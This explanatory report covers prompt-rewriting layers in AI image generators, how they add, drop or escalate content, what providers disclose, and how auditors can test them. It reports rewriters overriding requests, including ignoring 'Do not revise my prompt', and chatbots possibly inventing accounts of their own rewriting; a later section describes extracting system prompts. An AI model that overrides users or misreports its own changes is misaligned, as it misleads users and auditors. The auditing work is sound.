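# Prompt rewriting layers in front of AI image generators: added content, drift and escalation

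## What a prompt rewriting layer does and why it exists

A prompt rewriting layer is a language model that sits between the user and an AI image generator. It rewrites the words the user typed (the original prompt) into a new and usually longer description (the revised prompt), which the generator uses to make the picture. Providers' documents variously call this step revision, transformation, enhancement or "upsampling". In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) audited the layer in three commercial systems. They note that users do not control the layer and often do not know it is there, since the ordinary web interfaces do not show the revised text.

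### One request, from words to image

Suppose someone types "a birthday cake with candles" into a chat-based image tool. The example is constructed, and so is the rewriter's answer to it:

> A two-tier chocolate birthday cake stands on a wooden kitchen table, its eight lit candles casting a warm glow. A smiling girl leans in to blow them out, with pastel balloons out of focus behind her.

The rewritten prompt keeps the cake and the candles. Some of the new detail specifies things any picture of them must show, such as the cake's color and the number of candles. A request that leaves such things open is underspecified, as nearly every short request is. A picture of a cake doesn't need the balloons or the girl. With eight candles in front of her, the girl will probably look about eight years old, although neither text gives an age.

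Around this point, a prompt-layer filter checks the text against the provider's rules. Depending on the product, it checks the user's prompt, the rewritten prompt or both. If the text passes, the generator makes an image from it, and an image-layer filter checks the image before the user sees it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers the safeguards on the company's September 2026 image models, describes policy checks on the request, on all text and images that go into the image tool, and finally on the output.

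A user asks for a cake and gets a picture of a girl at a children's party. It is impossible to tell from the picture alone whether the rewriter or the generator added the girl, because the generator also fills in details missing from its prompt. Urman and colleagues' main criticism of earlier audits of image systems is that auditors who examine only the finished images cannot tell which stage introduced a bias.

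### Why generators want longer prompts than people write

The design goes back to DALL·E 3, OpenAI's 2023 image generator. Microsoft retired the model on Azure in March 2026, and The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* gave May 12, 2026 as OpenAI's own retirement date for it. The reasoning behind its rewriter still explains why such layers exist.

Image generators learn from pictures paired with captions. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues argued that the captions were the weak point. People captioning a photograph name the main subject and leave out details such as the sink in a kitchen, the colors and the positions of objects. Text scraped from the web can be worse. One picture of a bathtub was captioned with a fragment of an advertisement for a plumbing retailer.

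To remedy this, they built a captioner to rewrite the captions. It is a language model that takes a compressed numerical summary of an image and predicts a description word by word. They fine-tuned one version to write short captions of the main subject only, and another to write long captions that also covered surroundings, background, visible text, style and color. After running both over the whole training set, they trained three otherwise identical generators: one on the original captions, one on 95% short synthetic captions, and one on 95% long synthetic captions. Both generators trained on synthetic captions produced images that matched their text better than the baseline's did. The improvement was slight when the images were scored against the original captions and marked when they were scored against the long ones. In a further test of different mixtures, the highest share of synthetic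 captions worked best, and they trained DALL·E 3 itself on 95% synthetic captions and 5% original ones.

As a side effect, a generator that has learned almost entirely from descriptive paragraphs does poorly with a five-word request, because little of its training text looked like that. Betker and colleagues therefore gave the language model GPT-4 written instructions to expand short prompts into detailed descriptions of 15 to 80 words, a step they called upsampling. On DrawBench, a set of test prompts, the share of DALL·E 3 images that a vision-capable version of GPT-4 judged correct rose from 70.4% with the short prompts to 81.0% with the expanded ones. Two generators without the same training gained much less from expanded prompts, with DALL·E 2 improving by 3.4 points and Stable Diffusion XL by 4.2. That fits the explanation, though these models also differ in many other ways.

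The 81% is good evidence that expansion helps a generator include what the user asked for, but not that it leaves out what the user did not ask for. Although the judging model compared each image with the original prompt, its instructions told it to ignore any objects the prompt did not mention. An unrequested girl beside the cake would not have lowered the score. The rewriter's instructions even include an example of such additions, in which a request for a frog playing dominoes becomes a frog in a jacket and jeans playing against an elderly raccoon in a forest.

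In a cleaner, more recent experiment, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (*i1*, 2026) trained versions of one research model on the same images with different shares of long and short captions. They then scored each version from 0 to 1 on GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts that checks objects, their attributes and their relations.

| Captions in training | Short prompts as written | Same prompts repeated 12 times | Prompts rewritten by a language model |
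|---|---|---|---|
| All short | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| All long | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

The model trained on long captions scores lowest of all on short prompts and highest once a rewriter has expanded them, which is the case for adding a rewriting layer. Repeating a prompt, such as writing "a birthday cake with candles" twelve times, adds no information, but the middle column shows that repetition raised this model's score from 0.17 to 0.49. More than half of the gain from rewriting therefore came from length alone. It seems a rewriter could achieve much of its effect without inventing anything, although nobody would want to use repetition in a product, and the rewritten prompts scored higher still. Zeng and colleagues also caution that GenEval can diverge from human judgment, and theirs is a research model, so the numbers do not carry over to any commercial system.

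The other half of the argument, that people write short prompts, is only partly true. In *DiffusionDB* (2022), a collection of 1.8 million distinct prompts from users of the generator Stable Diffusion, the most common lengths are about 6 to 12 tokens (words or pieces of words), but many prompts are much longer. *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (2023) put the average in the same collection at about 30 words and the median at 26, with an average of 27 for another generator, Midjourney. These users were early enthusiasts on Discord, many of whom had presumably learned that long prompts gave better results, so we can infer little from them about people who type requests into a chat assistant today. Even 30 words is much shorter than what some rewriters produce. In Google's documentation, an 18-word request for a raccoon in formal clothes becomes more than 120 words.

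### Detail, policy and people

Prompt rewriting layers were first built to add detail, but a model that rewrites every request is also a convenient place to put rules. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes one rewriter that does three jobs at once.

The rewriting layer added "interesting details" to vague requests to make the image more compelling. It also brought requests within policy by removing the names of public figures and describing branded objects in generic terms. For example, it might deliberately change a request for a birthday cake with a famous singer's face on it to one for a cake with a dark-haired woman's face, so the user loses something they asked for.

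OpenAI also used the rewriter to vary the people shown. In an early trial, it found that the people in DALL·E 3's images were mostly white, young and female. It changed the rewriter's instructions so that the revised prompt would specify a wider range of people when a request left these traits open. On an internal test of how well the rewriting matched the intended behavior, the new instructions raised the score only from 60.8 to 64.0, while adding a second rewriting pass by a specially trained model raised it to 77.1. OpenAI launched with the 64.0 version because of trade-offs in speed, performance and user experience. It also reported that early versions sometimes went too far, adding people to scenes that had none or giving human characteristics to things that were not human.

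One of these jobs can trigger another. If the rewriting layer adds a girl next to the cake to make the prompt more detailed, the instruction to vary people then applies to her, because the request didn't specify her ethnicity.

Not every provider claims all three purposes. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, its documentation for DALL·E 3 on Azure, gave quality and safety as reasons for rewriting prompts and also mentioned more diverse images. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, which covers the Imagen generators, gives added detail and better images as the purpose. An auditor should not assume that a rewriter built for one purpose also serves the others.

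### Where the rewriter sits and what reaches it

In the simplest arrangement, an application submits a prompt, a separate call to a language model expands it, and the generator draws an image from the result. Google's Imagen rewriter works this way and is on by default for the Imagen 4 models. It receives only the submitted prompt, not earlier turns. If a user asks for a cake and then writes "now make the icing blue", the rewriter receives a second prompt that doesn't mention the cake, unless the application has combined the two.

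A chat assistant can do the rewriting instead, drawing on the whole conversation so far to write the generator's prompt. According to OpenAI's guide to its image generation tool, the main model revises the prompt automatically. In the guide's example, the request is for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The revised prompt gives the scarf to the otter, which the request had left ambiguous, and adds that both animals are "cute and friendly" in a "warm, heartwarming style", which the request had not mentioned. xAI's *Image Generation Tool* describes the same arrangement for the assistant Grok. In its example, a request for a surfing corgi in the style of a Japanese woodblock print reaches the generator with hardly a word added. The companies chose these examples for their manuals, so the examples show what a rewriter can do but not how often it does it.

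These assistants carry over images as well as text from one turn to the next. Grok can edit a picture from a previous turn. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide describes one interface for generating a single image from one prompt and another for conversations, in which the developer passes along earlier results and the model selects between editing the old picture and generating a new one. Anything the rewriter added in the first turn can therefore reappear in the second through the conversation text or the picture itself.

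The most elaborate arrangement puts a reasoning stage before the drawing. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a thinking mode that reasons about the request, can use live web search results and can produce several images from one prompt. This stage also handles policy, since OpenAI trained the model to turn requests that would break its rules into safe ones. Because the mode runs inside ChatGPT, it presumably has access to the earlier conversation, though this is not documented. This setup is hard to separate from an ordinary chat assistant, since xAI's tool can also search the web and write the image prompt from what it finds. For the cake, a search stage could add details from whatever pages came up that day, which would make the additions harder to reproduce.

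The same design can also be used for animation and video. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (November 2026) announces animated GIFs for an image product that is available through ChatGPT and other routes and makes 4 billion images a week. A language model very likely rewrites those requests as it does the ones for still images, but this too is inference. A rewriter for video has more to fill in, because a request for a clip of a cake doesn't say how anything should move.

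### Additions, drift and escalation

An addition is content in the revised prompt that the original neither states nor implies. In the cake example, the chocolate, the table, the balloons and the girl are all additions, even those that specify a detail the picture needed anyway. Whether an addition is unwanted is a separate judgment. People can also disagree about what a prompt implies. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, the original prompt asks for a watercolor of the Seattle skyline, and the revised prompt includes the Space Needle, a setting sun and the snow-covered peak of Mount Rainier. Most people would say that the Seattle skyline implies the Space Needle, but hardly anyone would say it implies a sunset, and the mountain is debatable.

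Drift is the tendency of revised prompts to move further from the user's requests over successive rewrites. Suppose the user has got the cake and the girl and now asks for blue icing. The second revised prompt includes blue icing but adds four more children. The user then asks for a few more candles, and the third revised prompt moves the party to a garden, adds a dog and makes the cake a small object on a table at the back. The blue icing and extra candles don't count as drift because the user asked for them, so each revised prompt is compared with everything the user has requested up to that turn. If the distances from those requests after the first three rewrites are d₁, d₂ and d₃, an addition in the first rewrite makes d₁ greater than zero, while drift means that the distances tend to rise.

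One addition therefore cannot be drift, however odd it is, because a single rewrite gives only one distance from the request and no earlier distance to compare it with. Keeping an addition across turns is not drift either. If the same girl stands by the cake in all three turns and nothing else comes in, the rewriter has made only one addition. Betker and colleagues included a similar case in their instructions to GPT-4. A request for a man holding a sword becomes a pale, white-haired figure in a dark forest with a glowing blue blade. When the user then asks for red light, the new description keeps the figure and the forest and changes little besides the color. The user is now adjusting a light that the rewriter added, but the description has moved no further from the request.

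Two revised prompts can also differ by chance. Google Cloud shows two rewrites of the same raccoon request, one with a tuxedo and a dramatic shadow, the other with a black jacket and a proud posture. Neither came after the other, so the difference is random variation. A change has to be larger than this to count as evidence of drift.

Escalation is drift towards greater intensity or towards content that a policy restricts. If the party scene moves from the kitchen to the garden and gains a dog, it has drifted without escalating. If the candles become sparklers in the second turn and a column of flame in the third, while the user asks only about icing, the rewriter has escalated the intensity. If it adds a glass of wine to the table, then several, then puts one in the girl's hand, it has escalated towards restricted content, though each step may look small enough to be acceptable on its own.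 If the user had asked for a wilder party each time, the rewriter would have been following instructions when it made the flames bigger.

Drift and escalation both require something to carry over from one rewrite to the next, so a chat assistant is the natural place to look for them. They can also occur when the rewriter is a separate call. In Google's web console, for example, a user can have a prompt enhanced and insert the result into the prompt box. If the user then has that text enhanced again, they have manually carried the first rewrite into the second.

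## Finding out what the provider discloses and obtaining the revised prompts

To tell an addition from drift, or either of them from chance, an auditor has to compare the revised prompts with what the user asked for. Most auditors start with only the user's half of that comparison. Before sending any requests, they should read what the provider has published about its rewriter, with seven questions in mind:

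1. Does the provider say that a rewriter exists?
2. What is the rewriter for?
3. What instructions does it follow?
4. What failures has the provider found?
5. How did the provider test it, and did any test run over several turns?
6. Can a user or developer read the revised text?
7. Can anyone switch the rewriting off?

Access to the revised prompts and a way to turn rewriting off are more useful than any description of the system, because an auditor who has both can test most other aspects of the rewriting. Without them, outsiders must either trust the provider's account or guess from finished images how prompts were rewritten.

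### What OpenAI's system cards disclose

A system card is a developer's published account of a system's safeguards, tests and known failures, so it is the natural place to look for faults in a prompt rewriter. OpenAI's 2023 card for DALL·E 3 contains far more about rewriting than its 2026 cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5.

| Question | OpenAI, DALL·E 3 card (2023) | OpenAI, Images 2.0 card (April 2026) | OpenAI, Images 2.5 card (September 2026) |
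|---|---|---|---|
| Does a rewriter exist? | Yes, ChatGPT rewrites requests | In part: thinking mode develops basic prompts and makes unsafe requests safe | No account |
| What is it for? | Detail, policy compliance, more varied people | Better-researched images, safety | No account |
| What are its instructions? | Described in outline | Not given | Not given |
| How does it fail? | Changed meaning, bias, clashes with users' preferences | No failures of rewriting described | No failures of rewriting described |
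| How did OpenAI test it? | Scored the revised prompts against the intended behavior | Tested only the whole system, with adversarial prompts | Tested only the whole system, with adversarial prompts |

In the DALL·E 3 card, OpenAI concedes that automatic rewriting can change a prompt's meaning, carry its own biases and go against what a user wants, and it shows examples of unwanted additions. OpenAI also published scores for different versions of the rewriter, but it notes that they are meaningful only relative to each other, so the launched version's 64.0 does not mean that 64% of its rewrites were right. In a separate test of requests for pictures of public figures, the system succeeded if it refused or changed the request so that no public figure appeared. This test measures compliance with policy, and an auditor checking faithfulness to the user would score some of the same rewrites as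 failures.

The Images 2.0 card mentions that the model transforms unsafe requests only as a reason why thinking mode produced fewer violating images. OpenAI gives no example of a transformed request. Readers can't tell whether the change happens in a revised prompt, where an auditor could see it, or only in the picture. They also can't tell how often the model does the same to a harmless request that looks like a harmful one, which most users would probably want to know.

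The 2.5 card covers checks on the text that goes into the image tool, but not who writes that text. OpenAI's developer guide to the tool describes automatic prompt revision and covers the same 2.5 models, so the card's omission does not show that OpenAI had stopped rewriting prompts. An auditor who read only the card would have missed the automatic revision.

OpenAI released Images 2.6 on November 4, 2026, with its own card. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page says the card covers capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and provenance (ways of showing where an image came from). This one-line summary doesn't mention rewriting, but the card itself might. Anyone auditing Images 2.6 should work through the seven questions using its card rather than reuse the answers for 2.5.

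Descriptions of a model's architecture can also mislead, since calling image generation "native" doesn't establish whether a particular product rewrites prompts. OpenAI's current tool for its GPT Image models still returns a revised prompt, although OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as "embedded natively" in GPT-4o, in contrast to the earlier DALL·E series. A reader might reasonably assume from this description that rewriting ended with DALL·E, because a model that both reads the conversation and makes the picture has no obvious need to hand over a written prompt.

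Neither the 2.0 card nor the 2.5 card reports a test over several turns of conversation. OpenAI may have run such tests without publishing them. It is aware of the problem, since its *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* warns developers that repeated edits can change details they meant to keep, and advises them to test the whole sequence of edits as well as each step.

### Reading the revised prompt through an API

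If a provider makes revised prompts available, it usually does so through its API, the interface a developer's program uses to send requests to a model. The answers below to the practical questions come from the developer documentation of four providers.

| Provider and product | Stated purpose of rewriting | Where the revised text appears | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, image generation tool | Better performance | `revised_prompt` field | None described |
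| Microsoft, DALL·E 3 on Azure (retired) | Quality, safety, diversity | `revised_prompt` field | None, and no way to customize it |
| Google Cloud, Imagen | More detail, better images | `prompt` field, if the original has fewer than 30 words | `enhancePrompt` set to false |
| xAI, Grok's image tool | None stated | `prompt` field | None described for the tool |

None of these pages describes a failure or a test of the rewriter. Google's only warning is that switching the rewriter off may affect image quality and how closely the images match the prompt. The pages also don't print the rewriter's instructions. Microsoft comes closest, explaining that a "safety and quality system message" guides the revision, but it doesn't reproduce the message.

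A developer using OpenAI's tool sends a request to a chat model through the Responses API and receives the image along with the revised prompt. The developer chooses the chat model and can also choose the image model. Because the chat model rewrites the prompt, anyone auditing the system this way has chosen the rewriter. Urman and colleagues paired GPT-Image-1.5 with a small model, gpt-5.4-nano, to save money, and began every prompt with "Generate an image of this:". They therefore tested a commercial rewriter in only one configuration. A ChatGPT user's request may go through a different model with different instructions. OpenAI cautioned in the DALL·E 3 card that ChatGPT and the API had different safeguards in some cases and could therefore give different results.

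The tool guide is also unclear about whether the field holds the final text. It mentions the chat model's revision, but also says that the image tool "automatically optimizes text inputs". These may be the same step, but if they are separate, the generator could be working from words the developer never sees.

To try to prevent revision, a developer can tell the chat model to pass the prompt on unchanged, then check the field to see whether it did. The model may not follow this instruction every time, so it is less reliable than a setting that turns revision off.

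OpenAI also has an Image API, which calls the image model directly. Its sample response includes a `revised_prompt` field, but the field contains placeholder text, so the sample doesn't show whether the current models fill it. The quickest way to find out is to send a dozen short prompts. If the field contains longer text, something has rewritten the prompts, but an empty field doesn't rule out rewriting.

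xAI is the reason for that caution. Urman and colleagues had planned to include its system in their audit. Around March 2026, before they could collect their data, the field that had held the revised prompt began to return an empty string for every request. By their account xAI was still revising prompts and had only stopped returning the text, so they had to drop the system from the study. Microsoft's documentation, by contrast, tells developers that prompt transformation isn't available for a model that doesn't return `revised_prompt`. That may well hold on Azure, but the xAI case shows that it isn't safe as a general rule.

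xAI has since provided some access again, at least by one route. Its documentation for Grok's image tool, last updated in August 2026, shows a `prompt` field containing the text Grok wrote for the image model, which xAI recommends using for debugging. Developers using xAI's software kit can also watch Grok's tool calls as they happen, including the text passed in each call. The documentation doesn't connect the `prompt` field to the one that went blank, so the auditor shouldn't assume both belong to the same rewriter. On the same page, xAI directs developers who "already have the exact prompt" to a separate endpoint that calls the image model without Grok. That suggests the endpoint uses their words as written, but xAI doesn't say so on that page.

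Google's Imagen has the most useful features for an auditor. Google Cloud's mid-2026 documentation describes a setting, `enhancePrompt`, that turns the rewriter on or off, so an auditor can run the same request through the same generator with and without it. This is close to an ablation, a comparison in which one component is removed and everything else is held fixed. A single call can produce up to four images, and in Google's example each image comes with its own rewrite, so one call also gives a first idea of how much the rewrites vary.

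Google's 30-word limit for returning the rewritten text would probably have excluded a large minority of the requests in the logs of Stable Diffusion prompts, where the median length was 26 words. The documentation doesn't explain whether Imagen leaves longer prompts alone or rewrites them without showing the result. An auditor could test this by making one batch of images from a 40-word prompt with the rewriting setting on and another from the same prompt with it off. If the batches differ consistently, Imagen is still rewriting the prompt.

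This setting belongs to Imagen. Google's Gemini models also make images, and Google Cloud's safety page for them describes refusals and filters but doesn't mention a rewriter. The page does list numeric codes that identify what kind of content a filter stopped and, in most cases, whether it was in the prompt or the finished image. One code applies only to finished images and means that a person or face appeared when the request's settings didn't allow it. If "a birthday cake with candles" came back with that code, the auditor would have good reason to think something had added a person, even without seeing the picture. The code wouldn't show whether a rewriter or the generator was responsible.

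Even a complete revised prompt doesn't always include everything the generator used. When a user edits a picture, the generator also receives that picture. Grok sets the shape of the image as well as writing its prompt. OpenAI explained in the card that if a filter classified a finished DALL·E 3 image as too suggestive, the system resubmitted the prompt with a hidden flag that steered the generator away from such content. Neither the original prompt nor the revised one would show why the second image differed from the first.

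### Extracted instructions and what chatbots say about themselves

When a provider doesn't publish its rewriter's instructions, users sometimes try to extract them. A chat assistant has a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the provider places before the conversation, and users can sometimes get the assistant to repeat it.

If the extracted text is genuine, it shows what the provider wanted the rewriter to do at that time, which helps the auditor choose what to test. If it included an instruction to put a person in every scene, for example, the girl beside the birthday cake would look like the result of that rule, and the auditor would know to try requests for empty rooms and bowls of fruit.

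It is hard to tell whether the extracted text is genuine, because a language model asked for its instructions can make up plausible ones. Invented text tends to change between attempts, so it helps to repeat the extraction in several new conversations, preferably from different accounts, and compare the wording. Stable wording isn't proof, because if an older system prompt has circulated on the web, the model may have learned it in training and recite that one. A stronger check is to find an unexpected rule in the extracted text and test whether the product follows it.

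Even genuine instructions can be a poor guide to what the rewriter does. In OpenAI's trials with DALL·E 3, new instructions raised the rewriter's score by only 3.2 points. When OpenAI kept the old instructions and added a second GPT-4 pass over the revised prompts, the score rose by 10.8 points. If OpenAI had launched with that second pass, someone who extracted only the assistant's instructions would have missed the part of the system with the larger effect.

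Published instructions are at least known to be authentic. Betker and colleagues printed the instructions they gave GPT-4, but those were for their own research, and ChatGPT may have used different text.

Asking the chatbot what it changed is much easier than extracting its instructions, but the answer is even weaker evidence. If the assistant writes the image prompt itself, as Grok does, the prompt may still be in the conversation data it works from, and it may be able to quote it correctly. It may also make up a plausible prompt, and the user couldn't tell the difference. If a separate model rewrites the assistant's request, the assistant doesn't have the revised prompt to quote. Answers about why something was added are even less reliable. If a user asks why there is a girl in the picture, the chatbot will usually give an explanation, but it may be unrelated to the actual cause.

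An auditor with API access can test how far to trust such answers by asking the model, after each image, to repeat the prompt it used and comparing the reply with the revised prompt the API returns. If they match word for word in 50 out of 50 cases, a quotation from the same model in a chat product becomes more believable. The quotation is still second-hand evidence, because the chat product may have different instructions, perhaps including one not to reveal the prompt.

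For most audits, revised text from the API is the first choice. Where that text is missing, a comparison with the rewriter on and off is a good second choice. Extracted instructions are useful for deciding what to test. A chatbot's description of its own rewriting isn't enough to support a finding by itself.

### What to record for each request

OpenAI's prompting guide recommends that developers switching image models save a baseline of typical prompts and reference images, along with the model, settings and results. An audit log needs all of that and somewhat more. The entry below is a made-up example.

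| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, exactly as sent | "a birthday cake with candles", in English, nothing added in front |
| Earlier turns, input images and any other instructions | None, new conversation |
| Route, date and time | OpenAI Responses API, December 1, 2026, 14:05 UTC |
| Chat model and image model | gpt-6-astra, gpt-image-2.5-sunburst |
| Settings | 1024×1024, medium quality, action set to "generate" |
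| Run | 7 of 30 |
| Revised prompt, in the language it came in | Full text of the `revised_prompt` field |
| Output | Image file and complete raw response |
| Refusals, errors and number of attempts | None, first attempt |

The auditor should name both models in the request, because the response may not identify them. In *Responses API*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asked how to tell which image model had handled a request. The response included the request's token count but apparently not the model's name.

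If the action setting in OpenAI's tool is left at its default, the tool may edit an earlier image in some runs and create a new one in others. The results will then vary for a reason that has little to do with the wording of the revised prompt. Choosing the same action for every run removes that source of variation.

Saving the complete response matters because one request can produce several revised prompts. Grok can generate an image and then edit it before answering, and xAI's interface returns a separate item for each step. If Grok searched the web first, the log should also include the search results.

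DALL·E 3 and Imagen returned every revised prompt in English, whatever the language of the request, but 52.6% of the revised prompts that Urman and colleagues got from GPT-Image were in other languages. The researchers translated these into English with two other language models before analyzing them. Translation can also add or lose details, so the log should keep each revised prompt exactly as returned and store any translation separately.

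Refusals should be logged because a refused request gives no revised prompt, and the gaps are unlikely to be random. Urman and colleagues sent DALL·E 3 each of their 8,960 prompts up to 25 times and got nothing back for 152 of them (less than 2%). Almost all the refusals concerned politics. DALL·E 3 refused 72% of the political prompts for China, in Simplified Chinese, and under 17% of those for the English-speaking contexts. Any average for Chinese political prompts therefore covers only the minority that were not refused.

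Retrying can also distort the sample. If the rewriter's wording varies and a filter blocks the more provocative versions, the text eventually returned will be one of the milder ones. The audit did not measure this effect, which is inferred from how such systems work, but an auditor could check for it by recording the number of attempts.

The log should also be complete from the first day, because the model may later become unavailable. For example, existing deployments of DALL·E 3 on Microsoft's Azure no longer work, so nobody can use them to recover a missing detail.

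### Why one run is not enough

Chance affects both the rewrite and the image made from it, so a single run gives very little idea of how often the rewriter makes a particular addition.

Suppose the rewriter adds a girl to the birthday cake in a fraction p of all runs. The chance of seeing her at least once in n separate runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 10%, five runs have a 41% chance of showing the girl at least once, and it takes 29 runs to reach 95%. If she appears in three of five runs, the 95% confidence interval for p is about 15% to 95%. If she appears in none of 30 runs, p could still be nearly 10%.

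How to divide a limited budget depends on the question. If an auditor tests m different prompts r times each, the uncertainty in the average result, expressed as a variance, is roughly

(B + W/r) / m

where B is the variance between prompts and W is the variance between runs of the same prompt. For a fixed total number of requests, this is smallest when r is 1, so an average over many kinds of request is best estimated by using as many different prompts as possible. That supports the decision of Urman and colleagues to analyze one rewrite per prompt, which they made partly to save money. But a single run of each prompt gives no estimate of W. The auditor then can't judge whether two rewrites differ because the requests differed or only by chance, and can't put a rate on any particular addition.

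As a compromise, the auditor can run the whole set of prompts once and then run a smaller selection, perhaps 30 prompts, 30 times each. If only the text matters, the auditor can request low-quality images to reduce the cost. With Imagen, eight calls of four images each would give 32 rewrites, but it is worth checking first that rewrites within one call vary as much as those from separate calls.

Each repeated run should start in a new conversation with any memory feature off, because an earlier rewrite may otherwise shape the next. If the auditor is comparing two settings or two models, alternating between them over the same few days is safer than finishing one before starting the other, because the provider can change the system in between. For a test over several turns, the auditor should repeat the whole conversation from its first message. Running only the last turn 30 times would show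 how much that turn varies after one particular history, but would miss any variation in the earlier turns.

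## Deciding which additions are unwanted

An auditor with a log of original and revised prompts can list everything the rewriter changed. The list will be long because short requests leave so much open. *Position* (2026), a paper on natural and formal languages, points out that a request such as "a cat" describes a huge class of possible images. Something has to choose among them to produce a picture, so an addition is not in itself a fault.

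If a rewriter leaves out a detail that the image has to show, the generator fills it in. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, asked DALL·E 3 for "a successful person" 20 times. A typical revised prompt described a tailored suit, a modern office and a city skyline. None of the 20 revised prompts mentioned ethnicity, gender or age, yet every picture showed someone who looked white, male and young.

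A system could also ask users what they want. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes one that asks people visual questions and writes the prompt from their answers. In a study with 128 participants, the system raised ratings of how well the images matched participants' intentions by 19.8%. But a product can't ask about every detail of an image, so it still has to guess most of them.

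Some developers specify what their rewriters may infer. The instructions in *Lens* (2026), a paper on an image generator, forbid changes to the objects, attributes and actions the user described, and allow only inferences that the input clearly implies. *PromptEnhancer* (2025) includes an instruction to avoid content unrelated to the input. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) describes its rewriter as a translator of intent and warns that expanding every prompt risks inventing details. All three protect what the user wrote, but "implied" and "unrelated" don't settle harder cases, such as whether to add balloons, which are related to a birthday cake, when the user asked only for the cake.

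### Four questions to ask of each change

An auditor can put four questions to every change in a revised prompt:

1. Does it contradict the request, or drop something stated that would affect the picture?
2. Does it change the subject?
3. Does it bring in people or attributes that the context excludes?
4. Would the user have had to forbid it in advance?

It is best to score each change separately, since one revised prompt can contain a harmless sunset and a serious mistake.

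The auditor can usually answer the first question by comparing the two texts. For the second, the auditor can show the revised prompt to someone who hasn't seen the request and ask what the picture is of. If the request was for a birthday cake and the answer is "a girl blowing out candles", the subject has changed. The answer to the third depends on the time, place and kind of world the user described, and on anything the user said earlier in the conversation.

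The fourth question is whether an addition fills in a detail that every such picture must have or introduces something the picture could do without. A cake has to be some color, and a user who cared could easily have named one. To keep the girl out, the user would have had to write "no people", and ruling out every other possible addition ("no balloons", "no dogs") would take an endless list. Forbidding things may not work either. In *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked for an "acrylic painting of a sunflower with bees" and received a long paragraph about pollen, petals and wispy clouds. The user wanted a simpler picture and tried again with "Do not revise my prompt", which had no effect.

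An addition shouldn't always count as a failure when only the fourth question gets a yes, because the balloons would then count as much as the girl. In that case, the judgment should depend on how much of the picture the new thing takes up and whether it is a person.

### Five kinds of change

The questions are easier to apply after the auditor sorts the changes by kind. These examples are all real, although OpenAI wrote the basketball request as a test.

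| Kind of change | Request | What the rewriter did | System and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied detail | "generate a banana" | Made it ripe, whole and unpeeled, on a white background | DALL·E 3, Baum and Villasenor |
| Demographic attributes | "a family" | Gave the five family members five different descents | DALL·E 3, Urman and colleagues |
| New people or objects | "an opposition politician in Australia" | Put the Sydney Opera House behind the politician and a koala in front | DALL·E 3, Urman and colleagues |
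| Removal or substitution | LeBron James as a jockey | Replaced the name with "a professional basketball player" | DALL·E 3, OpenAI |
| Style | "a lawyer in Finland" | Asked for a stylized digital illustration | GPT-Image-1.5, Urman and colleagues |

The revised prompt that added the koala also dropped the word "opposition" and described only "a generic politician". This omission is harder to notice than the koala and arguably the worse mistake. An auditor who looks only for new words will miss it, so auditors also have to check for missing ones.

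Many removals follow from policy. Conitzer and Leben, writing on an Oxford AI ethics site in 2024, quote instructions that ChatGPT was using that February. If a user named an artist whose latest work was made after 1912, such as Picasso, the rewriter had to replace the name with three adjectives, an artistic movement and a medium. Such a change fails the first question, but the log should mark it as a policy change because the provider intended it.

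Every picture has a style, just as every cake has a color, so a stylized lawyer is acceptable if the user didn't specify a photograph. Urman and colleagues collected a rewrite from Imagen that turned "a couple" into a man and a woman embracing on a beach at sunset, which is also acceptable as a single answer. If the rewriter never describes any other kind of couple, the problem is the pattern, as it is with the cultural stereotypes that the same audit counted across thousands of prompts.

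### The potato kings and the word "Japanese"

OpenAI's DALL·E 3 card gives two examples of rewriting that went too far. Both involve what OpenAI calls grounding, which means spelling out details so the generator doesn't fall back on its defaults.

The first example is a pair of descriptions of tiny potato kings. In one, the kings sit crowned on their thrones above a land of potato farms. In the other, they have a palace of golden potatoes, and a middle-aged Filipino man with curly dark hair and a young white woman with freckles listen attentively among the potato citizens. The humans don't contradict the request, since the kings are still there, and it is debatable whether they change the subject. They clearly fail the third question, because humans don't belong in a kingdom whose citizens are potatoes. They also fail the fourth, because nobody would think to write "no humans" in a request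 about potatoes. The rewriter was probably instructed to describe people's ethnicity and gender, and added people because there were none to describe.

The second example is a pair of prompts for an elderly gentleman in mid-century clothes reading a newspaper in a park, identical except that the second calls him Japanese. OpenAI reports that this word changed the man's ethnicity and transformed the blurred scene behind him. If the user had asked only for an old man in a park, "Japanese" would pass all four questions, since any picture has to give him some appearance. But if the user had asked for a park in Lisbon, the same word might also change where the park appears to be, and the revised text would not show it. The auditor therefore has to look at the picture after scoring the text.

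One pair of images is weak evidence, because two images from the same prompt can also have different backgrounds. Another test in the card gives some support. OpenAI's prompts placed a violinist of unstated ethnicity beside a guitarist. When the prompt called the guitarist Asian, the violinist tended to look Asian too, but calling the guitarist African had no such effect. A word describing one person can evidently change how another person looks, though the effect varies by group.

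### Demographic changes from DALL·E 2 to Gemini

Deliberate changes to the people in AI images began before DALL·E 3. In July 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique for prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique than without it. OpenAI didn't give the starting rate or explain how the technique worked.

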